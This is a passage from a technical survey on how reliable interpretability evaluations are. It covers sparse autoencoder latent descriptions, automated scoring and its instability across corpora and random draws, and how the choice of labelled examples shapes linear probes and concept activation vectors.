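Bouchacourt and Brison got more encouraging results. They wrote their descriptions using one medical corpus, CURE, and tested them on five others. They correlated a language model's predictions with whether the latent was among the 20 most active on a text or completely inactive. For descriptions written by a language model, the correlation was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 elsewhere. The descriptions therefore kept some of their value, but all six corpora were medical, and the drop might have been larger on sports news or code.

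*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar partial success with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Other people had produced those descriptions earlier from different datasets. Classifiers given only the descriptions still predicted better than chance whether the researchers' own activation data linked a latent to agency, events or the story's world. Beating chance on three broad categories is a weak test, but descriptions that reflected only their original datasets would probably have failed it.

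A harder test is to write new texts that fit a description and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which published descriptions failed. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to match did not activate it at all. It responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers picked these cases to show the strengths of their method, so they don't indicate how common such failures are.

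Some researchers had identified "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on worked-out solutions with activations on other text. Worked-out solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "but", so this comparison would also pick out latents for those words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 candidate latents in each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the configuration, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates.

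For each remaining candidate latent, they had a language model write texts that would activate it without containing reasoning, and reword reasoning passages so that it stopped firing. No latent they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature. Those criteria are demanding, and a latent that fires on a stray "wait" could still carry some information about reasoning. But the original comparison could not have separated the words from the reasoning, however many worked-out solutions it included, because the two nearly always appeared together.

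## Scoring feature descriptions on different texts

A description of a latent is a guess about how it will behave on texts the analyst has not looked at, so researchers test descriptions by making predictions from them. An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually have language models both write and test the descriptions, a process called automated interpretation. One model, the explainer, reads some activating texts and writes a description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in a set of texts. The score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

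Scoring feature descriptions dates from OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

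### How the scores work

Researchers now use several scores, including these four:

- Simulation. The scorer predicts how strongly the latent will fire, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A perfect match gives 1 and no relationship gives 0.
- Detection. The scorer reads a mixture of texts and picks out the ones that it expects to activate the latent.
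- Fuzzing. Some tokens in each text carry marks, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- Purity. The scorer rates how clearly each text fits the description, and the score is high if the texts that fit have higher activations than those that don't.

Detection and fuzzing scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. Suppose a detection test has ten activating texts and ten others. If the scorer recognises six of the activating texts and rejects nine of the others, the score is the average of 60% and 90%, or 0.75.

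In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives to simulation. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation.

A description may score low because the latent has no simple meaning or because the explainer failed to find one. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) try to avoid this ambiguity by scoring latents without written descriptions.

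A bad description can score well if the test texts are too easy. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If the non-activating texts are a random sample, hardly any will contain "stop", so the broad description will look almost perfect. Including texts about bus stops would reveal the error. Leaving out non-activating texts is worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that a test on highly activating inputs alone measures only recall, so even a description as uninformative as "English text" could get a perfect score for many latents.

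### Strong activations or the whole range

The examples shown to the explainer matter too. Paulo and colleagues described more than 500 latents using three sets of examples: the most strongly activating texts, activating texts chosen at random, and equal numbers of texts from each level of activation. They scored every description on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating texts.

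Descriptions based on the strongest examples were more specific. They ruled out non-activating texts better but missed more of the weaker activations. Their median detection score was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for both broader methods, and their median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.76 and 0.77.

Those differences are small, but the scores for some latents changed much more, in both directions. Given the strongest examples of one latent, the explainer described the idea of a buffer that separates or protects things. It added zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy when given examples from the whole range, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the score fell from 0.89, for a description about food based on the strongest examples, to 0.54, for a vague description about words near prepositions and articles based on the wider sample.

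An analyst who wants to predict every activation needs "Buffy" in the description, but it might be unnecessary for a monitor that reacts only to strong activations. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only the strongest activations would have hidden the weakness of the narrower descriptions.

Other tools have since adopted sampling by activation level. *DECODE* (2026), which helps researchers diagnose why a description failed, takes five examples from each of four activation levels and collects descriptions from three explainers. For vision models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people judge descriptions against all inputs, not only those that activate the neuron most strongly. They used importance sampling to choose the most informative images, which made the test about 30 times cheaper than sampling images uniformly.

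### Changing the corpus and redrawing the examples

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how far scores depend on choices like these. The researchers compared the wording of descriptions for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B latents and also scored the descriptions. They varied the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the random draw of ten examples from the top 100, the explainer and the wording, changing one at a time. They made five draws for each latent and also compared three SAE architectures.

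They used two main measures of stability. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares lasting differences between latents with changes in the score of a single latent:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

Suppose three latents score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one draw and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on another. Each latent's score changes by only 0.1, while scores differ widely between latents, so the ICC is about 0.95. The paper treats an ICC below 0.5 as poor. The estimated ICC can fall below zero when scores vary more within latents than between them.

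The other measure, the top-k Jaccard lift, compares two lists of the k highest-scoring latents. Jaccard overlap is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Lift is this overlap divided by the overlap expected from two random lists, which is k/(2N − k) for N latents. With 190 latents and lists of ten, the expected overlap is 10/370, or 0.027. Two lists that share two latents have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11, and a lift of 4.1. Sharing one latent gives a lift of 1.9, and sharing none gives zero.

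Scores depended heavily on both the draw and the corpus. The ICC ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 across draws, depending on the score and the model, and from 0.02 to 0.41 across corpora. Detection scores were much more consistent when only the explainer changed (0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus) or only the wording changed (0.82 and 0.93).

The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores. The paper's main text attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia to the random draw. For detection on Apertus, it attributes 50% to the corpus and 11% to the SAE architecture, the highest share that architecture reached. The detailed results give somewhat different figures:

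| Share of variance, Pythia / Apertus | Corpus | Random draw | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% / 39% | 50% / 47% | 2% / 3% |
| Detection | 60% / 46% | 20% / 17% | 1% / 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48% / 29% | 11% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Purity | 24% / 23% | 63% / 62% | 0% / 1% |

The explainer and the wording account for the rest. The shares for the five choices add up to about 100%, so they show each choice's effect relative to the others and leave out consistent differences between latents.

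The architecture column is not fully comparable with the others. Different SAEs have different latents, and even the same design can learn different ones from another random seed, so the researchers could compare only whole sets of scores. The corpus shares seem to include changes in individual latents' scores as well, because mean detection scores on Pythia differed by only 0.03 between corpora, far too little to produce a 60% share on its own.

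Average scores depend about as much on architecture as on the corpus. On Pythia, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. Comparing two SAEs on the same corpus may also cancel out much of the corpus effect. The study therefore gives more reason to avoid selecting individual latents by score, or comparing scores between papers, than to avoid comparing average scores within one carefully matched experiment.

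### Latents that get no score

A latent that never fires in a corpus gets no description there, and so no score. A study that requires ten activating sequences also leaves out many latents that rarely fire, and describes the more active ones. Of 264 Apertus latents that fired in at least one corpus, only 130 had ten activating sequences in any single corpus. For Pythia, 143 of 258 did.

Paulo and colleagues saw something similar in a larger sample. They ran 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 dataset through the language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations of an SAE's 131,000 latents. About 15% of the latents never fired, compared with only 1% on the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data.

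Among latents that fired often enough, the median detection score was similar on both datasets, at 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile. This is consistent with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, where the corpus had large effects on the scores of individual latents but averages stayed fairly steady. However, the median excludes latents that a corpus fails to activate.

### How much of the difference is noise

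Changing the corpus changes both the kind of text and the particular examples, so the corpus share mixes sampling error with real differences between domains. For example, a latent that responds to court rulings should score differently on GitHub code even if the scoring method has no fault.

The researchers argue that noise must account for much of the instability in scores, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two collections of general web text. The Pile is much more varied than that description suggests. *The Pile* (2021) lists 22 sources, and its general web crawl makes up only 18% of the text. The researchers used a version without some copyrighted sources. According to *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024), that version is 24% web crawl, 19% biomedical papers from PubMed Central, 12% papers from arXiv, 10% GitHub code and 8% legal text.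 A latent for equations or legal citations could easily behave differently on C4 because the text is different, even without noise.

The overlap between the top-ten lists is also weak evidence. The paper reports a below-chance lift of 0.68 for simulation scores from the Pile and C4 on both models. But in its detailed results, 0.68 is the average over all six pairs of the four corpora on Pythia, and the average for Apertus is 0.97. With about 190 latents, the average lift would be 0.97 if three pairs shared one latent each and 0.65 if only two did, so the gap between 0.68 and chance amounts to about one shared latent. For detection, the average lift was well above chance, at 4.3 on Pythia and 9.2 on Apertus.

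Repeated draws from a single corpus give more direct evidence of noise. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The test texts or the scorer must therefore have caused most of the variation.

Small tests make such swings likely. Each detection score in the study uses ten activating and ten non-activating sequences. At the average score of about 0.62, chance alone would give a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.11. The scores of different latents had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 to 0.06, so a test that small can hardly rank them. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per latent, which would cut the standard error to about a third of that size.

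The draws also differed by more than ordinary sampling error can explain. On Pythia, the mean simulation score over all latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each latent had been sampled independently, an average over more than 200 latents should have moved by only a few hundredths. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, with means from 0.46 down to −0.13. The scores of many latents therefore shifted together, perhaps because the random seed for each draw selected the same positions in every latent's list of top sequences.

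An ICC can be misleading when all the scores shift together. Suppose three latents score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on one draw and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on another. Every score drops by 0.4 and the order stays the same, but the version of the ICC that the researchers used for draws gives −0.6. A version that ignores shared shifts gives 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both kinds and warns that the first, simpler version is invalid when conditions differ systematically.

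The shared shifts do not explain all of the instability. Lift depends only on the order of the latents, and for simulation scores it was 0.82 across draws on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, about what two random lists would produce. The rankings were therefore unreliable, but the draw's share of the variance does not isolate sampling error. It also cannot be subtracted from the corpus share, because the draws came from the top 100 sequences while the corpus comparison used the top ten. A better test would take the top ten from two separate samples of the Pile and from one of C4. If results differed as much between the two Pile samples as between the Pile and C4, noise alone could explain the difference between the corpora.

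### When a stable score is misleading

The study wrote and tested each description on text from the same corpus, so a description can score well and still apply only to that corpus. One Apertus latent had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 in all four corpora, but its descriptions were about headings in the Pile, physical properties in C4, attributed statements in Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. An analyst using only one corpus would have seen a decent score and, as with BERT's neuron 221, no sign of the other descriptions.

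Different descriptions can also reflect a single broader concept. One Pythia latent seemed to respond to bacteria and infections in the Pile and to computer viruses in code, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. "Viruses and infections" might cover both. Scoring that broader description on medical text and code together, or the Pile description on code, would help test this.

Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for latents from GPT-2 small. The activating texts had 1.9 marked tokens on average and the non-activating texts had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. This rule required the number of marks in the non-activating texts as an input. A version that estimated this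 number from the unlabelled texts was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new latents (0.902 compared with 0.844).

The language models do not seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of text matching numbers of marks, the score from one model, a Llama, changed by only 0.001. But the result shows that a high score does not prove that a description is informative, and repeated draws would not expose a flaw present in every test.

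Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 latents on two sets of texts. The average was 0.48 on Neuronpedia's short snippets and 0.33 on longer passages cut at random points from web text. Most of the gap came from the difference in length, which was 17 tokens for the snippets and 64 for the passages. The latents ranked fairly similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. On the longer passages, swapping in descriptions of other latents reduced the average to 0.01, so the real descriptions were informative. Two papers could therefore report simulation scores of 0.48 and 0.33 only because their test texts differ in length.

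### The stability check

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a check to run before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw because it is the easiest to repeat. They then calculate the ICC and the top-k Jaccard lift. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means the list of best latents is close to random. Checking that the descriptions stay similar is not enough, as the algebra latent showed.

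None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws or across corpora on either model. The lift threshold is easier to pass because, with 190 latents, pairs of top-ten lists need to share only slightly more than one latent on average. Researchers would also do well to report the version of the ICC that ignores the shared shifts between draws.

Checking a feature description on random samples from one corpus tests only for sampling error, so a claim about several kinds of text also needs to be checked across corpora.

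The paper also asks researchers to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- how many activating examples they used and how they selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

This list omits the scorer, the length of the test texts and the choice of non-activating examples, all of which can affect a score. The study used 32-token sequences, a single scorer (Gemini Flash), one layer from each model and at most 267 latents in any condition, so its percentages may not hold in other set-ups. The researchers say that a comparison must pass the check to be reliable, but that passing does not show that a score measures interpretability.

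## How labelled examples decide which concept a probe finds

To train a probe, analysts choose a concept and label a set of examples, whereas they describe a neuron from the texts that activate it. Training favours any direction in activation space that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and several concepts may separate them equally well.

### Choosing the negative examples

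Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a probe for politicians. In the table below, the first row is a positive example and the others are possible negatives:

| Example | Politician | Political | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | yes | yes | yes |
| The Democratic Party | no | yes | no |
| Serena Williams | no | no | yes |
| teaspoon | no | no | no |

If all the negatives are names of other people, like the third row, the labels fit "political" as well as they fit "politician". The probe may then find a feature that responds to all political content. If the negatives are random words, like the last row, the labels also fit "person", because few random words are people's names. A dataset with all four kinds of example rules out both alternatives, but it doesn't rule out others such as "in the news", since politicians are in the news more than most people.

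The number of each kind of negative example matters too. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 politicians' names and 100,000 random words, of which 100 are other people's names. A neuron that fires on every person's name and nothing else would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 91% and an F1 score of 0.95 as a politician detector. If the researcher raised the number of other people's names to 1,000, precision would fall to 50% and F1 to 0.67.

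Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. They calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport. The exception was the neuron for hockey players, which appeared to respond to Canada.

### A title neuron that also fires on headings

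Another of their neurons seemed to detect the titles of arXiv papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on these titles, and the rest were on section titles.

A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a neuron fires on every title token and on 2% of other tokens, all of them in section headings. In a test with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 other tokens chosen at random, it makes 1,000 correct detections and about 20 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.99. In whole papers, titles might make up 1% of the tokens. The neuron would then fire on 1,000 title tokens and 1,980 heading tokens in every 100,000, so titles would account for only 34% of its activations.

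A larger random sample would contain more headings, but they would still be 2% of the negatives and F1 would still be 0.99. Using headings for all 1,000 negatives would lower precision to 50%, but a researcher would first have to suspect that the probe responds to headings.

Labels that apply to a whole text, such as "French", raise a further problem. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the text before training these probes, which discards information about where the neuron fired. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token has the same average as a neuron with an activation of 5 on French nouns alone, if one token in five is a noun. The researchers therefore went back and recorded the activation on every token. They found that many of their neurons for programming languages do not fire inside code comments, which an average over a whole file would hide.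 (Which tokens to keep in the first place is a separate choice.)

### Why the direction depends on the data

More data from the same source would not solve these problems, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a model represents two properties along directions u and v, so that its activation on an example is

x = t u + s v + noise

Here t is the label, +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. In a probe for French, t could be +1 for French texts and −1 for English ones, while s measures how formal a text is compared with the average. The researcher labels only the language, so s is a nuisance variable. We assume that s follows a bell curve around zero and is unrelated to t.

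With unlimited data from Q, the source of the probe's examples, the best linear direction for separating the two classes is

w ∝ S⁻¹u

where S is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how widely activations spread in each direction among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse turns w away from directions with a lot of spread. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that no other score separates the classes better if both follow bell curves with the same covariance. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, arrives at the same direction for such classes if the data are unlimited.

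Now let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each axis, and let k be the standard deviation of s in Q. Then, with I as the identity matrix,

S = 0.01 I + k² v vᵀ

w ∝ u − 0.6 × [k² / (k² + 0.01)] × v

The 0.6 is the overlap between u and v. The formula contains k, a property of Q, but not the number of examples.

If every text in Q is equally formal, k is zero and the probe's direction is u. A text's score is then t plus noise, and the noise would have to reach ten standard deviations to cause a mistake. If the researcher then applies this probe to texts whose formality has a standard deviation of 2, the score becomes t + 0.6s + noise. The last two terms together have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the score falls on the wrong side of zero about 20% of the time.

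The direction (0.8, −0.6) would have avoided this. It is perpendicular to v, so s has no effect on the score, which is 0.8t plus noise. A probe using this direction would make almost no mistakes on either set of texts. But training on Q does not favour it. It even looks slightly worse on Q, because noise of eight standard deviations is enough to cause a mistake.

The probe improves quickly once Q contains some variation in formality:

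| Standard deviation of s in Q | Best direction in Q | Errors where s has a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 20% |
| 0.1 | (0.96, −0.28) | 9% |
| 0.2 | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.2% |
| 2 | (0.80, −0.60) | almost none |

A little variation is enough in this example because the noise is so small. With noisier activations, Q would need more.

### Logistic regression or difference of means

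A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. In the calculation above, this gives 2u however much s varies, because s averages zero in both classes. The difference of means therefore recovers the direction in which the model represents French. Used as a detector, it still misclassifies 20% of the texts with varied formality, even if the labelled examples came from such texts.

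In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on activations from LLaMA-2 models reading simple true and false statements. They argue that logistic regression can miss a feature's direction because it tilts away from any overlapping feature that varies in the data. To test this, they added each probe's direction to the activations on false statements and checked whether the model then called them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. Both probes were trained on statements about which country a city is in and tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary. On the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression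 did better at making the model treat true statements as false.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the two extremes in three newer models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that changed the model's behaviour most were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction in between had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than the plain difference of means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

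A probe direction that classifies well is weak evidence about the direction in which a model represents a concept, because it also depends on which other properties happened to vary in the probe dataset.

### When two properties always occur together

So far s has been unrelated to the label. Suppose instead that every French text in Q is formal and every English text is informal, so that s always equals t. Then

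x = t (u + v) + noise

and both methods give the direction u + v, or (1.6, 0.8). On an informal French text, where s is −1 and t is +1, the two contributions to the score cancel exactly and the probe can only guess. No other method could do better with these data, because a model with a single property along u + v would produce exactly the same activations.

A few exceptions can be enough to separate the two properties. If s equals t in 95% of examples and −t in the other 5%, the direction S⁻¹ × (difference of means) is about (0.85, −0.52), which is almost perpendicular to v and classifies the exceptions almost perfectly. The difference of means gets about 41% of the exceptions wrong, because they barely change the averages. It is the safer estimate of u when a nuisance variable is unrelated to the label, but it can be much worse when the two are correlated.

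Researchers can deliberately add examples that break a correlation between the intended concept and another one. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the statement. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that had learned "likely text" would get many of the negated statements wrong, so training on both original and negated statements favours truth over likelihood. Training on both also improved the probes' performance on other datasets. But the statements were all simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

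Exceptions do not always work as well when data is limited. Activations often have thousands of dimensions and a probe dataset may have only a few hundred examples, so many directions will classify every training example correctly. Logistic regression without a penalty then moves towards the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe trained this way can use a correlated property even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy. The correlated property only has to match the labels on the examples nearest the boundary.

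Suppose a probe for gender takes two inputs, gender and profession. The examples nearest the boundary have gender values of +1 and −1 and profession values of +0.5 and −0.5, with matching signs. A probe that uses gender alone has a margin of 1. Giving profession half as much weight as gender raises the margin to 1.12, provided the other examples stay at least that far from the boundary. Accuracy is 100% either way, so it can't be used to detect that the probe relies partly on profession. A researcher who then removed the probe's direction from the activations to erase gender would also erase some information about profession.

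Probes also tend to rely on properties that vary a lot in the data. Researchers usually train them with a penalty on the square of the weights. If one property varies five times as much as another, a probe can get the same spread of scores from it with a fifth of the weight, which makes the penalty 25 times smaller. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, using 1,000 artificial examples in which a misleading property matched the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the real one. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading property. When the data had enough extra dimensions of noise, the regression used the noise to fit the 10% of examples where that property didn't match the label.

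The proposed remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. When there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, probes trained on whitened data were almost perfect on new data where the misleading property no longer predicted the label. Researchers can use whitening without knowing what the misleading property is, but the training data must include some examples where that property and the label differ. Otherwise, a probe cannot separate the two, even after whitening.

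Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that a probe can detect a concept without being trained on any examples of it. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on activations from the image classifier ResNet50. For each object, they then trained a decoy probe, using as positives images that the original probe had wrongly flagged as containing the object. The decoys detected the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

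The directions of the ordinary probes and their decoys had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity arises because the images for each decoy were chosen using the ordinary probe. The decoys may also have learned something close to the concept. For instance, if most of the false alarms for "horse" were cows, the decoy could have learned a body shape that both animals share. Even so, an accuracy of 81% is poor evidence that a probe has found the object itself, because a probe trained without the object achieves most of that accuracy.

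### One image classifier and two sets of explanations

Researchers who study image classifiers call a probe's direction a concept activation vector. They typically train the probe on images of a concept, such as stripes, and use random images as negatives. Different random images give different vectors. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. As N grows, the vector approaches a limit that depends on where the random images come from.

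The formulas are especially simple for the difference of means. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, give its average and covariance as

average = μ₂ − μ₁

covariance = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where μ₂ and Σ₂ are the mean and covariance of the activations on the n₂ concept images, and μ₁ and Σ₁ are those for the n₁ negatives. The covariance is the sampling error. The average does not depend on the sample size, but it changes if the researcher draws negatives from a different source. Schnoor and colleagues call that choice "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work had largely overlooked it.

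In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how changing the whole probe dataset affects explanations of a model. They applied three explanation methods to one network, a ResNet18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and ran each method with two datasets. ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103, and both have labels for objects and their parts.

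The simplest method was to predict the network's output from the objects in each image and report the objects with the largest weights. The explanation for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with the ADE20k dataset, but was plaything and road with the Pascal dataset. The explanation for "corn field" included field and plant with ADE20k, but tire and dog with Pascal.

They also used NetDissect, a method that labels each neuron with the object that best matches its activations. Of the 123 neurons that they labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different labels. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

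Finally, they trained concept activation vectors for 32 objects. These detected objects reasonably well within their own collections, with an average area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Also, a collection can explain a prediction only in terms of the objects it labels. That can't be the whole reason for the hockey result, though, because Pascal has a "grandstand" label, which appears in its explanation for car showrooms.

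The low similarity between vectors is harder to interpret. Part of it may be sampling error, since vectors from two halves of ADE20k would not match exactly either. As the French example showed, two good probes can also point in different directions because different nuisance variables vary in their data, even if the network represents a dog in only one way. The result does mean that a vector from one collection can't be treated as the network's own direction for "dog".

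Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested each method on only one network, recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, though they acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels. Their advice makes sense for claims about what the network usually responds to, but it can conflict with the need to separate concepts. If two properties nearly always occur together in the training data, a sample that resembles that data will contain very few examples with only one of them, and the researcher will have to find or construct more.

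### Gendered words in a set of biographies

The choice of labelled examples also affects tests of interpretability tools. A test of whether a method called SHIFT could use SAE latents to repair a biased probe used biographies of nurses and professors from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies that researchers use to study gender bias. In the training set, gender predicted profession perfectly, so s always equalled t. A linear probe for profession was trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M, averaged over each biography. On a test set where gender and profession were unrelated, the probe was only 63% accurate, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unbiased data.

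To apply SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that affect the probe most and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task, in this case the ones about gender. The person's judgement supplies information that the labels lack. After this step and further training on the biased data, the probe's accuracy rose to 93%, which seemed to show that SAE latents are useful in practice.

A later replication found that most of the improvement did not need the model's more complex features. The researchers had switched off 55 latents, and 10 of these came from the embedding, the stage at which the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet combined it with any context. Latents at that stage can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". The replication measured accuracy on the unbiased test set, and also in the worst-performing group:

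| Latents switched off | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

The overall accuracies in the last two rows are close, so the later latents did help. For the worst-performing group, though, the 10 token-level latents did much better than the other 45.

An even simpler approach, which needed no SAE, was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and then train a new probe on an early layer. This probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. A probe on the layer used in the SHIFT experiment reached 86.5% accuracy. With another model, a probe trained on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

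In these biographies, a short list of words carries most of the information about gender, so a tool that could detect only individual words would also pass the test. SHIFT may still work on harder problems. A better test would use two concepts that no word list can separate, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely agrees with the user.

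## Testing probes on data unlike their own

To find out how much a probe depends on its dataset, researchers train it on one dataset, freeze its weights and test it on another. They can then train a second probe, called the refitted probe, on the new dataset and compare the two probes on examples neither has seen.

If both probes do badly, the property may be missing from the activations, or present in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. If only the frozen probe does badly, the activations still predict the new labels, but along a different direction. Even then, the model may represent the property the same way in both datasets, as in the French example.

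Sometimes a probe does badly on a new dataset only because its threshold is wrong. Suppose its scores average 0 for negative examples and 2 for positive ones, with a threshold of 1. If every score rises by 3 on the new dataset, the probe labels nearly every example positive, even though positive examples still score higher than negative ones. Many studies therefore report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

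A refitted probe can also do well by learning a shortcut that exists only in the new dataset. The performance gap between the refitted and frozen probes then exaggerates how much the frozen probe missed.

### A probe that does worse than guessing

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On held-out questions, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 language models. They then tested frozen probes for eight of the models on other datasets. The average AUC over three of these datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across the models. On a fourth, HaluEval, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

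Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the model's activations on HaluEval did predict the labels. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. Reversing the answers of the probe with an AUC of 0.18 would give 0.82, so whatever it detected went with correct answers in TruthfulQA and mostly with incorrect ones in HaluEval.

Training on three datasets and testing on another worked much better for some models:

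| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | Same probe on three other datasets | Probe trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They are smaller than the others and weren't trained to follow instructions, so the study can't establish which difference matters.

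### Truth probes across 18 datasets

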